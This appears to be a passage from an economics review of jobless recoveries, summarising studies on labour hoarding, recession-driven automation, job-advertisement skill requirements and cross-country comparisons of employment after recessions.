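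Differences between states support this. In the sample period, unemployment rose from 3.3% to 11.2% in Florida but only from 4.4% to 7.1% in Kansas. Lazear and colleagues compared sites in the same month and found that a rise of five percentage points in local unemployment went with a 3.9% rise in output per hour. New company-wide software could not produce this result, because it would have helped every site at once. Quality scores did not fall, so workers were not simply rushing.

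Most of the response came from workers who had been slower than the median before the recession. Their output rose by almost 6% for the same five-point increase in unemployment, while the output of faster workers hardly changed. This counts against the idea that firms gain by dismissing their weakest workers, since at this company the slower workers improved the most.

But the company was growing for most of the period, so it rarely had reason to make the deep, selective cuts that Berger describes. The main measure also leaves out idle time, because the company's computers timed people only while they handled a transaction. And the results may not apply to managers or office staff whose output nobody can count.

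For the economy as a whole, Lazear and colleagues could only check whether workers had become better educated, and they used pay to estimate the productivity of each educational group. The shift toward better-educated workers accounted for about 19% of the rise in productivity during the recession. The calculation doesn't capture differences in productivity between workers with the same schooling, which matter most in Berger's model.

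If fear of unemployment raised effort, effort should decline as jobs become easier to find. Unemployment fell from 10% in October 2009 to about 3.5% ten years later. If everyone responded like the staff of this one company, that fall would have lowered productivity by about 5%, or half a point a year. This rough extrapolation is more than half of the 0.8 points that Gordon and Sayed attribute to rehiring. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm whose staff slow down has to hire more people to fill the same orders.

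### Why productivity stopped falling in recessions

In 1913 the economist Wesley Mitchell called the workers who kept their jobs in a depression "the picked troops of the industrial army" (quoted in Fernald and Wang, *Why Has the Cyclicality of Productivity Changed?*, 2016). He expected productivity to rise in recessions and fall in booms, as it would if firms dismissed their weakest workers first. By the early 1960s, better data had shown the opposite, and economists turned to labour hoarding to explain it. Fernald and Wang cite a survey of firms in the 1981–82 recession in which the typical firm, at the low point, paid for 8% more hours than its production required. Workers spent half of that extra time on useful tasks such as maintenance and training, and were more or less idle for the rest.

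The pattern then weakened. Galí and van Rens (2020), in *The Vanishing Procyclicality of Labour Productivity*, report that the correlation between output per hour and output fell from 0.63 before 1985 to 0.07 afterwards (1 would mean they move in perfect step). The correlation between output per hour and hours worked fell from 0.23 to −0.43.

Galí and van Rens think hiring became cheaper, so firms had less reason to respond to a slump by keeping their staff and asking less effort of them. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the share of workers who left employment each month fell from about 4% to 2%. In their model, having fewer leavers to replace makes each additional hire less costly, and the total cost of hiring drops from 3% of output to 1%. No agency measures effort, so they used workplace injuries, which tend to rise when people work harder. Fluctuations in the injury rate became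 much smaller after the mid-1990s, as their theory predicts.

Fernald and Wang also find that firms now vary the intensity of work less. They divide TFP growth into changes in technology and changes in utilisation, meaning how hard people work and how many hours machines run. Utilisation became far steadier after the early 1980s, while technology fluctuated about as much as before. The decline of manufacturing, where firms can easily slow a production line, may be part of the reason. In *Vanishing Procyclicality of Productivity?*, Wang attributes most of the change in TFP to service industries.

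These studies assume that effort falls in a slump, but the service company's staff worked faster. Both can be true, because people may process each order faster and still spend more time waiting for the next one. The service company sent people home when work ran short, so they spent little time waiting.

Gordon and Sayed doubt that firms changed as much as the correlations suggest. Their equation gives the following responses to a 1% change in output outside recessions.

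| Period | Hours, same quarter | Hours, next four quarters | Hours, total | Productivity, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–85 | 0.46% | 0.26% | 0.72% | 0.28% |
| 1986–2006 | 0.38% | 0.41% | 0.79% | 0.21% |
| 2007–19 | 0.31% | 0.12% | 0.43% | 0.57% |

By this measure, the response of productivity fell only from 0.28% to 0.21% after 1985, although the later figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. Gordon and Sayed attribute the decline mainly to a calmer economy, in which swings in output were less than half as large as before, so hours had time to catch up. After 2009, quarterly growth became erratic, hours again lagged behind output, and productivity moved with output more than ever.

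The dispute matters for explaining the earlier jobless recoveries. If cheaper hiring or weaker unions permanently changed firms in the 1980s, that could help explain why jobs returned slowly after 1991, 2001 and 2009, although Galí and van Rens think slow recoveries have a separate cause. Gordon and Sayed find excess layoffs only in 2008–09 and 2020, so their account does not explain the recoveries of 1991 and 2001.

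The recovery that began in 1991 came during a long period of slow productivity growth, at 1.5% a year. The recovery that began in late 2001 came in the middle of the computer boom, when productivity was growing at more than twice that rate, a pace that lasted until 2004. Of the three recoveries, the 2001 one has the productivity record that best fits automation.

### Could poor measurement hide automation?

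The slow productivity growth of the 2010s is evidence against continued automation only if the statistics are roughly right. Official figures may miss improvements in products, free online services, and the time staff spend building software or reorganising a business. If they missed more and more of this, true productivity could have grown quickly while measured productivity stagnated.

Estimates for single years are uncertain. Gross domestic product and gross domestic income should be equal, since one adds up spending and the other adds up the income it creates. Yet in 2007, output grew by 2.0% on the first measure and fell by 0.9% on the second, which is why Gordon and Sayed use an average of the two. Their NBER paper *Productivity Growth before and during the Pandemic* (2022) put productivity growth in 2020 at 4.1%, while the 2024 version put it at 5.6%.

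The error could hide a decade of rapid growth, however, only if it grew every year. A constant omission lowers growth by the same amount before and after 2010, so correcting it would not remove the slowdown. The statistics would have to have omitted an additional 1.3% of output each year for growth in 2010–19 to have matched the earlier average of 2.4% instead of the reported 1.1%. By 2019, true business output would have been about 14% higher than the official figure.

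Automation that replaces existing workers is also easier to measure than a new kind of product. When an insurer handles the same number of claims with half the clerks, hours fall, and statistical agencies count hours fairly well. A free map on a phone may make people better off without appearing in output, but it does not eliminate a clerk's job at the insurer. If automation caused the job losses, the missing output would have to come from the same firms that were shedding routine workers, and they would have to sell it at prices that understated its quality by more each year.

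Unmeasured investment could instead have exaggerated the surge of 2009. Suppose a company employs ten people to develop new procedures that will bring gains in five years. If the statistics do not count those procedures as output, dismissing those people raises measured productivity at once, although the company has only given up future gains. Fernald and Wang found no sign that growth in this kind of investment explains why TFP became less procyclical, but they warned that the data are poor.

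## Whether the slump sped up the replacement of workers by technology

Productivity can grow slowly across the whole economy even if automation speeds up sharply in the places that lost the most business. Economists can test for this by comparing American cities, because the 2007–09 recession hit some much harder than others. If slumps speed up automation, firms in hard-hit cities should have bought more labour-saving equipment than firms elsewhere and asked for different skills when they hired again. They should have bought less if weak demand delays investment.

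### Cheap disruption against delayed investment

Firms may adopt technology faster in a slump because they lose little by stopping to reorganise when they have few orders. Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel build on this idea in a model where reorganising and retraining also take time away from production, which deepens the recession.

A slump also makes the benefits of new technology less certain. Suppose an insurer could install software now and lose $3 million of business during the change. The software will save $5 million if sales recover but only $1 million if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The average saving is $3 million, so the insurer would just break even. If it waits a year until the outlook is clear, the change might cost $4 million, but it can skip the change if sales haven't recovered. Waiting is better because it gives the insurer an even chance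 of gaining $1 million and no risk of a loss. A firm whose bank has cut off its credit may have to wait even if it is sure of the savings.

Across the economy as a whole, firms usually delay investment in a slump, and Hershbein and Kahn (2016) note in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* that investment tends to rise and fall with output. But total investment includes lorries and warehouses, so it could fall even while some firms bought more of the equipment that replaces workers. Hershbein and Kahn looked for such firms by studying job advertisements.

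### What employers asked for in hard-hit cities

Their data came from Burning Glass Technologies, which gathered job advertisements from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. They had nearly 100 million advertisements for 2007 and 2010–15, but none for 2008 or 2009. To follow individual firms, they kept only the roughly 60% that named the employer. They recorded whether each advertisement asked for education, experience, computer skills or "cognitive" skills, and identified the cognitive skills from words such as "research", "decision" and "math".

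In 2007, 34% of the advertisements asked for some level of education. In 2010–15, 57% did. This national rise proves little, because advertising online became cheaper and employers may simply have written longer advertisements. Hershbein and Kahn therefore compared 381 metropolitan areas, using each area's mix of industries to predict how badly the recession would hit it:

predicted job growth in a city = Σ (industry's share of the city's jobs × industry's national job growth)

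shock = predicted growth in 2006 − predicted growth in 2009

A city with many car factories counts as hard-hit because car factories cut jobs across the country, whatever the city's own employers did. A city's actual unemployment rate would be a worse measure, since it might be high because employers there had already switched to more skilled workers. Below, a "hard-hit" city is one whose shock was larger than those of 90% of cities, and a "less-hit" city is one whose shock was larger than those of only 10%. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose about two percentage points more in the hard-hit city than in the less-hit one, but the gap closed within a few years.

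Detroit and Pittsburgh are close to these two cases. In 2007, about a third of job advertisements in each city listed an education requirement. By 2010 the share had risen in both cities, by nearly ten percentage points more in Detroit. Unemployment later returned to its old level in both cities, yet Detroit's employers were still asking for more in 2015.

Across all cities, the gap in education requirements was 5.4 points in 2010 and 4.1 points in 2015, so about three-quarters of it remained. The gap is just as large within occupations, so a change in the mix of jobs on offer does not explain it.

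| Extra rise since 2007 in hard-hit cities, within occupations (percentage points) | Education | Experience | Cognitive skills | Computer skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 2011 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2012 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 2013 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 2014 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

By 2015, the gap had clearly shrunk only for computer skills, the category most obviously connected to new technology, and the remaining gap there could be due to chance. The other three categories support the idea of a lasting change.

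Nearly half of the overall increase in skill requirements came from firms that asked for more than they used to. Most of the rest came from firms that advertised only after the recession and had higher requirements than those that advertised only before it. Some of the firms that stopped advertising may have closed, in which case a city could have more skilled jobs even if no surviving firm had reorganised. Economists call this the "cleansing" effect of recessions. Bajo, Bennhoff and Ferrari (2025), in *Not-so-Cleansing Recessions*, accept that the firms that enter are more productive than those that close, but add that the economy also loses some product variety, so it may not be better off overall.

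Hershbein and Kahn had only one year of advertisements from before the recession, so they could not check whether job requirements were already rising faster in the cities that it would hit hardest. Such an earlier difference is less likely because employment and computer purchases had moved in much the same way in those cities as in the others before the recession.

### Computers and other equipment

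For more direct evidence on technology, Hershbein and Kahn used surveys in which the market research firm Harte-Hanks counted the personal computers at each business site. Between 2006 and 2012, sites in hard-hit cities added 1.5 more computers per pre-recession employee than sites in less-hit cities. That is a very large difference, since the average site started with 0.75 computers per employee and added 0.93. A few extreme values inflate the gap, but it is still statistically significant from 2008 to 2012 without them. By 2014 it had narrowed and could have been due to chance.

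Firms that bought equipment also tended to raise their skill requirements. In hard-hit cities, these requirements rose by 30% to 50% more at firms that had added many computers than at firms that had added few or cut back. Among publicly traded companies, those whose property, plant and equipment had grown most also raised their requirements more.

These links are weaker evidence of automation than they may seem. A firm may buy a personal computer for an analyst it has hired, rather than to replace a worker. A financially healthy company can also afford both new equipment and better-qualified staff, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other.

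The comparison of cities also leaves out anything that affected all of them equally. Tight credit and uncertainty about the national economy could have reduced investment everywhere, even as the loss of local customers led firms in Detroit to buy more computers than firms in Pittsburgh. The results are evidence against the idea that weak local sales delay new technology, but they do not show that American firms as a whole adopted it faster because of the recession.

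Comparing cities also gives a rough test of whether the slump only brought forward changes that would have happened anyway. If it did, as the model by Kopytov and colleagues implies, less-hit cities should have caught up after a few years. By 2014 they may have begun to catch up in computers, but not in the education, experience or cognitive skills that employers required. Either the recession changed hiring more permanently than the model implies, or employers had raised their requirements for reasons unrelated to technology.

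### New technology or plentiful applicants

An employer with 200 applicants for one job may require a degree just to shorten the list, or to hire a graduate at a wage that would not have attracted one before. Neither reason depends on new technology, and the requirement should fall away again when applicants become scarce.

Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016), in *Downskilling*, found that employers' skill requirements fell as the labour market tightened. To rule out other causes, they looked at places where the boom in fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, had made workers harder to find. Employers there asked for fewer skills even in industries that didn't use the drilling technology or depend on local customers. The researchers concluded that these reductions had reversed much of the earlier rise in education and experience requirements. A surplus of workers seems to have the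 opposite effect. When American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan, employers raised their requirements in occupations that veterans often enter.

Hershbein and Kahn reply that Modestino and colleagues rely heavily on the dip in 2012. The dip is visible in the table above, but so is the rebound in 2013. They give several other reasons for thinking that plentiful applicants were not the main cause:

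- Adjusting for unemployment, employment and resignations at each level of education reduces the gaps in education and experience by only a tenth to a fifth, and hardly changes the gaps in cognitive and computer skills.
- The firms that raised their requirements early were the ones that still had high requirements in 2015. On average, 60% to 70% of a firm's increase between 2007 and 2010 lasted.
- Requirements rose more at the firms that were buying equipment, which a surplus of applicants would not explain.

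They accept that some employers took advantage of the weak labour market early in the recovery to raise their hiring requirements. In 2010, education and experience requirements rose more for machine operators and similar workers than for other workers, but this difference disappeared within a few years.

Their case is strongest for the later years, when unemployment no longer differed between the two groups of cities, but the labour market had not fully recovered. In 2015, the employment rate of people with no more than a high school diploma was still about one percentage point lower in hard-hit cities, relative to 2007. Employers may also keep a degree requirement out of habit once they find they can fill the job with a graduate. A lasting increase in requirements is therefore good evidence of a lasting change in hiring, but new technology may not have started that change.

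### Clerks and machine operators

If firms were automating routine work, the effects should be clearest among the two main groups who do it, office and sales workers and machine operators. Hershbein and Kahn found that these two groups fared very differently.

| In hard-hit cities, compared with less-hit ones | Routine office and sales jobs | Routine manual jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in 2009 | Rose slightly more than in other jobs | Rose by 1.5 points more than in other jobs |
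| Share of employment | Rose slightly | Fell by about 2 points, then recovered half of this by 2015 |
| Skill requirements | Rose more than in other jobs | No lasting extra rise |
| Wages by 2015 | About 0.5% higher relative to other jobs | Little change relative to other jobs |

Hershbein and Kahn think software made some office and sales workers more valuable. A salesperson who can analyse customer data may sell more, but someone still has to close the sale. Machines that inspect parts on an assembly line, by contrast, can replace the inspector.

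This account is plausible, but it makes automation a weaker explanation for missing jobs. The places that bought the most computers did not lose a larger share of their clerical and sales jobs, even though computers are supposed to have replaced clerks as well as factory workers. The losses were in manual work, and that result comes partly from how Hershbein and Kahn defined a hard-hit city. Cities with many factories and building sites counted as hard-hit because those industries were cutting jobs everywhere. Foote and Ryan point out that middle-skill jobs have long been more sensitive to the business cycle, partly because volatile industries employ so many middle-skill workers. Weak demand also explains more easily than automation why half of the lost share came back.

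Hershbein and Kahn suggest that rising job requirements slowed the recovery by leaving many people with the wrong skills at once. A bookkeeper who lost her job in 2009 might find in 2010 that the same job required a degree and experience with a database. If employers had raised their standards gradually, fewer people would have had to retrain at the same time. But job advertisements show what employers asked for, not whom they hired or how long a vacancy stayed open, so we cannot use them to measure how much this mismatch reduced employment.

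Hershbein and Kahn cannot separate automation from restructuring. They say they cannot tell whether firms changed because disrupting work in a slump loses little output, because managers turned from growth to efficiency, as in Koenders and Rogerson's model, or because layoffs had become easier to justify, as in Berger's. Their results are consistent with a firm that used the slump to dismiss its weakest workers and bought computers for their replacements.

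Requirements for experience, cognitive skills and computer skills rose more in industries that sell mainly to local customers. This suggests that lost sales prompted many of the changes. If so, weak demand set off the reorganisation, even where technology determined which workers firms wanted afterwards.

### States with few new firms

Burger and Schwartz linked jobless recoveries to a falling share of routine jobs. They also tested whether jobless recoveries come from a less dynamic economy, and found that states where people started fewer businesses were more likely to have them.

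The link with routine jobs shows where recoveries were likely to be slow, not whether the slump made firms automate faster.

The long decline in the number of new businesses appears to be a cause of weak job growth separate from automation and surplus staff. According to Equitable Growth's *Jobless recoveries and the decline of startups*, the economists Pugsley and Şahin found that this decline makes employment fall further in recessions and recover more slowly once output grows. They calculated that if Americans had still been starting businesses at the 1980–85 rate, the recovery in employment would have been two years further along.

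The decline in new businesses also weakens the more hopeful version of the cleansing argument, because when recessions close old firms, fewer modern employers open to replace the lost jobs. Mehrotra and Sergeyev's findings on new and young firms suggest that tight credit after 2008 made the decline worse, but it had begun long before the crisis.

### Changing industries in good times and bad

Technology is only one reason why workers have to move from shrinking industries to growing ones. Tastes change, and so do trade and exchange rates. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland (2020), in *Secular Labor Reallocation and Business Cycles*, studied the effect of all such shifts on unemployment in more than 200 urban areas between 1980 and 2014. They measured the shift in each area as:

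reallocation = ½ × Σ |industry's share of jobs at the end − its share at the start|

Suppose factories fall from 40% of a city's jobs to 30%, while hospitals rise from 20% to 30%. The changes add up to 20 percentage points, and half of that is 10, so one job in ten has moved to another industry. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland then converted this share to an annual rate.

Recessions make lasting shifts of jobs between industries hard to measure, because factories lay off more people than hospitals do and rehire them later. To leave out these temporary changes, the researchers measured each slump from the peak in national employment until employment returned to that level. They predicted how much each area's jobs would shift between industries from its initial mix of industries and how those industries fared elsewhere. They then compared areas with the same predicted job growth but different predicted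 shifts, to avoid comparing growing areas with declining ones.

In recessions, areas with one standard deviation more predicted reallocation had unemployment rates about 0.5 percentage points higher by the time national employment reached its low. The effect faded as employment recovered. Reallocation made no detectable difference in expansions. The result for recessions holds without the 2008–14 episode, so it does not depend on the financial crisis.

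Chodorow-Reich and Wieland date recessions by employment rather than output, which makes their results relevant to jobless recoveries. The harm from reallocation was greatest when employment reached its low, which in 2010 was months after output had started to grow.

Chodorow-Reich and Wieland argue that the way wages adjust explains why the shift of jobs between industries raises unemployment more in recessions than in expansions. When the economy is strong, growing hospitals raise pay faster than shrinking factories, so people who leave factories look for work in hospitals. In a slump, factory wages should fall, but employers rarely cut them, so factories stop hiring instead. Hospital pay doesn't rise far enough above factory pay to attract many of the unemployed, who keep looking for factory jobs that no longer exist. When the researchers let wages adjust freely in their model, the shift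 between industries raised unemployment much less in a recession. In national pay data, wages rose faster in growing industries during expansions but not during recessions, which supports their explanation.

However, faster reallocation cannot explain why recoveries became jobless after 1990, because reallocation slowed from about 1.3% of jobs a year in 1980–83 to 1.0% in 2000–05 and 0.7% in 2008–14. Employment recovered quickly after the recession of the early 1980s, when reallocation was fastest. Chodorow-Reich and Wieland argue that reallocation could still have raised unemployment as much after 2008, because the slump was deeper and left more employers unable to cut wages as far as they needed to. When they adjust their model to match that recession, the mismatch between where people look for work and where the vacancies are adds 1.15 percentage points to unemployment, about a fifth of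 the total rise.

Chodorow-Reich and Wieland measure the movement of jobs between industries. This misses much of the change that the automation explanation describes, because most of the decline in routine work has happened within industries. Workers who have to change occupation may face the same difficulty as those who have to change industry, but the study did not test this.

Even so, their result makes it harder to divide unemployment into a structural part and a cyclical part. Suppose two cities each have to move the same number of people out of factories, one in a boom and the other in a slump. Only the second has higher unemployment as a result. The extra half-point depends on both the factory losses and the slump, so it makes little sense to attribute it entirely to either one. Government spending that shortened the slump could have reduced this unemployment without saving the factory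 jobs, because more of the workers would have found jobs elsewhere.

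## Whether other rich countries show the same pattern

Firms in Germany and Japan can buy the same computers and robots as firms in the United States, and routine jobs have declined in most rich countries. If these machines cause jobless recoveries, employment should have started to lag behind output in those countries too. If only American recoveries changed, the cause is more likely to be how American firms hire, dismiss staff or use technology.

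### Seventy-one recessions in 17 countries

Graetz and Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, ran this test on 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011. Their data cover 28 industries in 17 countries, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and much of Western Europe. They measure employment by total hours worked. They count a year as a recession year if output fell for most of it, and count the next two years as the recovery. They then compare growth in those years with growth in ordinary expansion years.

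| Growth compared with an expansion year, in percentage points | Hours, 1970–85 | Hours, change after 1985 | Output, 1970–85 | Output, change after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession year | −1.78 | −0.50 | −3.46 | −0.43 |
| First year after | −1.95 | −0.29 | −1.74 | −1.09 |
| Second year after | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.46 | −0.24 |

Hours grew slowly after recessions both before and after 1985. The only statistically significant change after 1985 was slower output growth in the first year of recovery. Employment therefore did not weaken relative to output, whereas in a jobless recovery it would have.

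A slowdown in hours as severe and lasting as the American one was not typical of rich countries, though the estimates don't rule out a milder one. In the first year, the plausible international range for the change is about −1.5 to +0.9 points. The same method applied to American industries alone gives −1.4, just inside that range. In the second year, the American figure is −2.2, well outside the international range of about −1.4 to +0.4.

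Annual data also blur the start of a recovery. Graetz and Michaels's rule makes 2009 the first year of the American recovery, although output fell until June. The same applies to any country where output fell only in the first half of that year, so recent recoveries may look weaker than they were. When the two economists allow for conditions that all countries shared in a given year, the slowdown in industries' first-year output growth shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.4 and could be due to chance. Hours still show no significant slowdown, so the finding about employment is more reliable than the one about output.

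### Routine industries were already slow to recover

Graetz and Michaels next asked whether industries with more routine work had become slower to regain jobs. They scored each industry by the tasks its US workers did in 1980. Finance, retail and several kinds of manufacturing score high, while farming, transport and education score low. The table gives the additional effect on hours in an industry one standard deviation more routine than average, again compared with expansion years.

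| Additional effect on growth in hours, in percentage points | 17 countries, before 1986 | 17 countries, change after 1985 | US, before 1986 | US, change after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession year | −0.72 | +0.20 | −0.50 | −0.93 |
| First year after | −0.57 | −0.27 | +0.66 | −2.01 |
| Second year after | −0.10 | +0.19 | +0.47 | −0.66 |

Across the 17 countries, routine industries already had deeper recessions and slower recoveries than other industries before 1985, and the gap did not widen significantly afterwards. Summaries of the paper often confuse the lack of a significant widening with the lack of a gap. Jaimovich and Siu, for example, report that since 1985 routine industries have not had significantly slower employment recoveries than other industries, but the estimates imply a first-year gap of about 0.8 points since 1985, compared with 0.6 before. Graetz and Michaels are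 clearer in a short article for VoxEU, where they explain that these industries recovered slowly "even before 1985". The gap probably reflects how strongly these industries depend on the business cycle, since it existed before most offices had computers.

In the United States, routine industries did go from recovering slightly faster than others to recovering much more slowly, which supports Jaimovich and Siu's account of that country. But the American industry data begin in 1977, so the earlier figures are based on the recessions of the early 1980s and the strong growth that followed.

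The result is similar for robots. Graetz and Michaels estimated the share of each industry's working hours in 1980 spent on tasks that robots can now do. In other rich countries, industries with a high share had slower job recoveries than others before 1986, and the gap shrank afterwards. In the United States, these industries were no slower than others to recover jobs before 1986, but they were slower in the first year of later recoveries.

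Computers are a partial exception that the paper's abstract leaves out. In industries where information and communications technology made up more of the capital stock, hours grew more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, by an additional 0.5 to 0.9 points depending on the sample. Output in these industries did not slow in the same way, so this is the pattern the automation explanation predicts. But the difference had largely disappeared by the second year, and only the larger estimate is clearly distinguishable from chance.

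Graetz and Michaels also found no new weakness in recoveries among workers with a mid-level education, who do much of the routine work. The American figures for this group don't fit the automation explanation well. In routine industries, the first-year slowdown after 1985 was 1.6 points for mid-level workers but 4.1 points for university graduates, whose jobs computers were expected to complement.

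The test's main limitation is that it compares industries, while most of the decline in routine work happened within them. If a bank automates the work of 50 clerks and replaces them with 50 analysts, its total hours do not change. Outside the United States, routine industries did not shrink relative to other industries in the long run after 1985, although routine occupations were shrinking. The industry scores therefore miss much of the change they are meant to capture, so a weak result counts less against the automation explanation than it first appears to.

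### Why Jaimovich and Siu reach the opposite verdict

Jaimovich and Siu studied 14 European countries between 1971 and 2012 and concluded that recoveries there had become jobless too. They used quarterly figures for the number of people in work per head of population, and measured each recovery as follows:

strength of recovery = growth in the four quarters after the trough ÷ loss between peak and trough

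| Average share of the loss regained in the first year | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, Europe | +144% | −73% |
| Output, Europe | +161% | +151% |
| Employment, United States | +41% | −45% |
| Output, United States | +194% | +176% |

A figure of −73% means that after the recession ended, employment fell by almost three-quarters as much as it had during the recession. Output recovered about as strongly as before.

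Whether to divide by the loss is the same choice that separates Jaimovich and Siu from Galí and colleagues on the American figures. It can reverse the verdict even when nobody disputes the data, as in this invented case:

| | Early recession | Later recession |
|---|---|---|
| Output: loss, then growth in the next year | 4%, then 4% | 2%, then 2% |
| Employment: loss, then growth in the next year | 1%, then 1% | 1%, then 0.5% |
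| Share of output loss regained | 100% | 100% |
| Share of employment loss regained | 100% | 50% |

The later recovery was weak but no more jobless than the earlier one when measured by growth rates, because output growth slowed by two percentage points and employment growth by only half a point. But output regained all of its loss both times while employment regained only half, so the later recovery was jobless when measured by the share of the loss regained.

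Dividing by the loss is a problem in Europe, where some recessions hardly reduced employment. If employment falls by 0.1% and then rises by 0.5%, it has regained 500% of its loss, and one such case can greatly change the average. The early European recoveries have a standard deviation of 518%. Jaimovich and Siu report that a fall in the average as large as theirs would occur by chance less than 4% of the time. That calculation appears to assume equal variation in both periods, but the early recoveries varied about twice as much as the later ones. Without that assumption, the probability is about 10%.

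Jaimovich and Siu list only 11 recessions before 1990, three of them German and none from Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands or Sweden. They list about 30 afterwards, more than 40% of them from the crisis of 2008–09. Part of the apparent change may therefore come from adding countries, or from the banking crisis itself. The test also includes no data on occupations, so even a real slowdown in Europe would not show that the loss of routine jobs was the cause.

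Other evidence suggests that the slowdown is not just a product of this measure. Jaimovich and Siu cite Gaggl and Kaufmann, who studied 16 countries other than the United States and found that employment had become slower to recover relative to output, though less so than in America. They also cite Furukawa and Toyoda, who link jobless recoveries to job polarisation in Japan.

### Counting people or counting hours

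Another reason for the disagreement is that Graetz and Michaels count hours, while Jaimovich and Siu count people. Delmez (2019), in *Jobless recoveries after financial crises*, compared recoveries in 15 rich countries between 1960 and 2010, allowing for differences in output growth. Over four quarters, the share of people in work grew by 0.22 percentage points less after a financial crisis than after other downturns, but hours per worker grew by 0.22 points more. These effects cancel out, so a study of total hours alone would find almost no difference. Over eight quarters, the share of people in work grew by 0.60 points less and hours per worker by 0.28 points more.

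Firms in Germany and Japan largely cut working hours in 2008–09 instead of dismissing people. When orders return, a German factory can restore its staff to full hours before it hires anyone. The number of people employed would then grow little, even though few had lost their jobs. The same slow job growth can therefore be a much milder problem in Germany, where workers are returning to full hours, than in the United States, where they are waiting for vacancies.

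Delmez's results also support at least the credit part of the weak-demand explanation. She suggests that firms short of credit lengthen hours instead of hiring because they would have to finance the costs of recruiting. The finding is statistically significant only after 1990, when most of the crises in her data occurred. The International Monetary Fund (2010) likewise found that financial crises and collapses in house prices continue to hold back job creation during recoveries.

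Delmez adds that the United States and other English-speaking countries were on average less prone to jobless recoveries than European and Asian countries. Her average covers fifty years, most of them before American recoveries changed, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that jobless recoveries are an American problem.

### Routine jobs in Europe's hardest-hit industries

If a slump makes firms replace routine workers sooner, the European industries that lost the most business in 2008–09 should have shed routine jobs fastest. Rabensteiner and Alexander Guschanski, economists at the University of Greenwich, tested this using 2003–18 survey data from 15 Western European countries. Routine work was declining in these countries. Hours worked in an occupation one standard deviation more routine than average grew 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points a year more slowly than hours in the average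 occupation.

Rabensteiner and Guschanski measured how far output fell in each industry between 2007 and 2009, then compared hard-hit industries (at the 90th percentile of the shock) with less-hit ones (at the 10th). Routine jobs did better relative to other jobs in the hard-hit industries than in the less-hit ones. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points a year in a direct comparison, and about 2 points when they predicted each industry's losses from those of the same industry in the United States to exclude purely local causes. The difference lasted until the data end in 2018.

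The evidence on investment is similar. By 2010, the capital stock of hard-hit industries had grown by about 3% less since 2007, and the gap remained statistically significant until 2013. Computer equipment may also have grown more slowly, by nearly 10% up to 2012, but that estimate is imprecise and the difference later disappeared. These results are consistent with firms postponing new technology because of lost sales, uncertainty or tight credit. By contrast, Hershbein and Kahn found that firms in hard-hit American cities bought more computers.

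The contrast is inexact because one study compares industries and the other compares cities. Neither can detect an effect that reached every industry or city at once. Rabensteiner and Guschanski's estimates suggest there may have been such an effect in Europe, since the decline of routine jobs sped up by 0.8 to 1.4 points a year after 2009 in the industries least affected by the recession. The recession did not necessarily slow automation across Europe as a whole, even if it did so in the industries that suffered most.

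### Whether easier firing explains the difference

Rabensteiner and Guschanski suggest that labour regulation could explain the contrast with America. A slump makes it cheaper to reorganise where employers can dismiss people freely, but not where the law keeps dismissal expensive. Their paper is inconsistent about the result. According to the abstract, routine jobs declined faster in less regulated labour markets, but according to the introduction, they declined faster in countries with less flexible labour markets.

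The estimates agree with the abstract. They use an index on which a higher score means less regulation, and the advantage of routine jobs in hard-hit industries shrinks as the score rises. The size of the estimates implies that the index runs from 0 to 1 in the calculation, although the paper lists the scores out of 100. On that reading, they imply the following effects for three countries:

| Country | Freedom from labour regulation, 2007 | Effect of a severe shock on annual growth of routine jobs, direct comparison | Same, predicted from US losses |
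|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 41.5 | +1.0 points | +2.2 points |
| United Kingdom | 79.0 | +0.3 points | +1.4 points |
| Denmark | 99.9 | −0.1 points | +1.0 points |

Even in Denmark, the least regulated country in the sample, a severe shock did not clearly speed up the loss of routine jobs. Rabensteiner and Guschanski describe the American labour market as more flexible than any in Europe except Denmark's. If it responded like a European market with equally light rules, the recession should have had little effect on routine jobs or even protected them. Regulation can therefore explain why the slump protected routine jobs less in some countries than in others, but not why it would have destroyed them faster in the United States.

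The result is also uncertain because it depends on 15 countries and on an index that combines the cost of dismissal with minimum wages, collective bargaining and limits on working hours. The margin of error is probably too small, because the calculation treats occupations within a country as largely separate evidence even though they share the same national rules.

Gal, Hijzen and Wolf (2013), in *The Role of Institutions and Firm Heterogeneity for Labour Market Adjustment*, isolated the effect of job protection more carefully. Using data from 20 countries, they compared firms above and below the size limit under which some countries exempt small firms from dismissal rules. Where protection was stronger, firms cut fewer jobs when sales fell but reduced earnings per worker by more, through lower pay or shorter hours. Differences in how firms responded to lost sales accounted for about 40%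 of the variation between countries in employment growth at the start of the crisis, but job protection by itself explained little of that variation.

Easy dismissal is a better explanation for a deep fall in employment than for a slow recovery. Employers have reason to hesitate before hiring someone who will be hard to dismiss, so strict rules should delay the return of jobs as well as limit their loss. TUAC's *Employment Protection Legislation* (2026), a brief from a body that represents trade unions at the OECD, cites studies in which the two effects largely cancel out. Unions have an interest in that conclusion, but Graetz and Michaels also suggest that more flexible labour markets may have helped European employment to recover.

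Easy dismissal can still produce a jobless recovery if it lets firms keep their best workers, as in Berger's model. This version of the restructuring explanation gains the most support if firing rules explain the difference between America and Europe. The timing is harder to reconcile with that account. The IMF found that unemployment had become more responsive to output in many countries over the two decades before 2010, and attributed this partly to looser job protection and more temporary contracts. European recoveries should then have become more like American ones. Jaimovich and Siu's figures suggest that they did, but Graetz and Michaels's do not.

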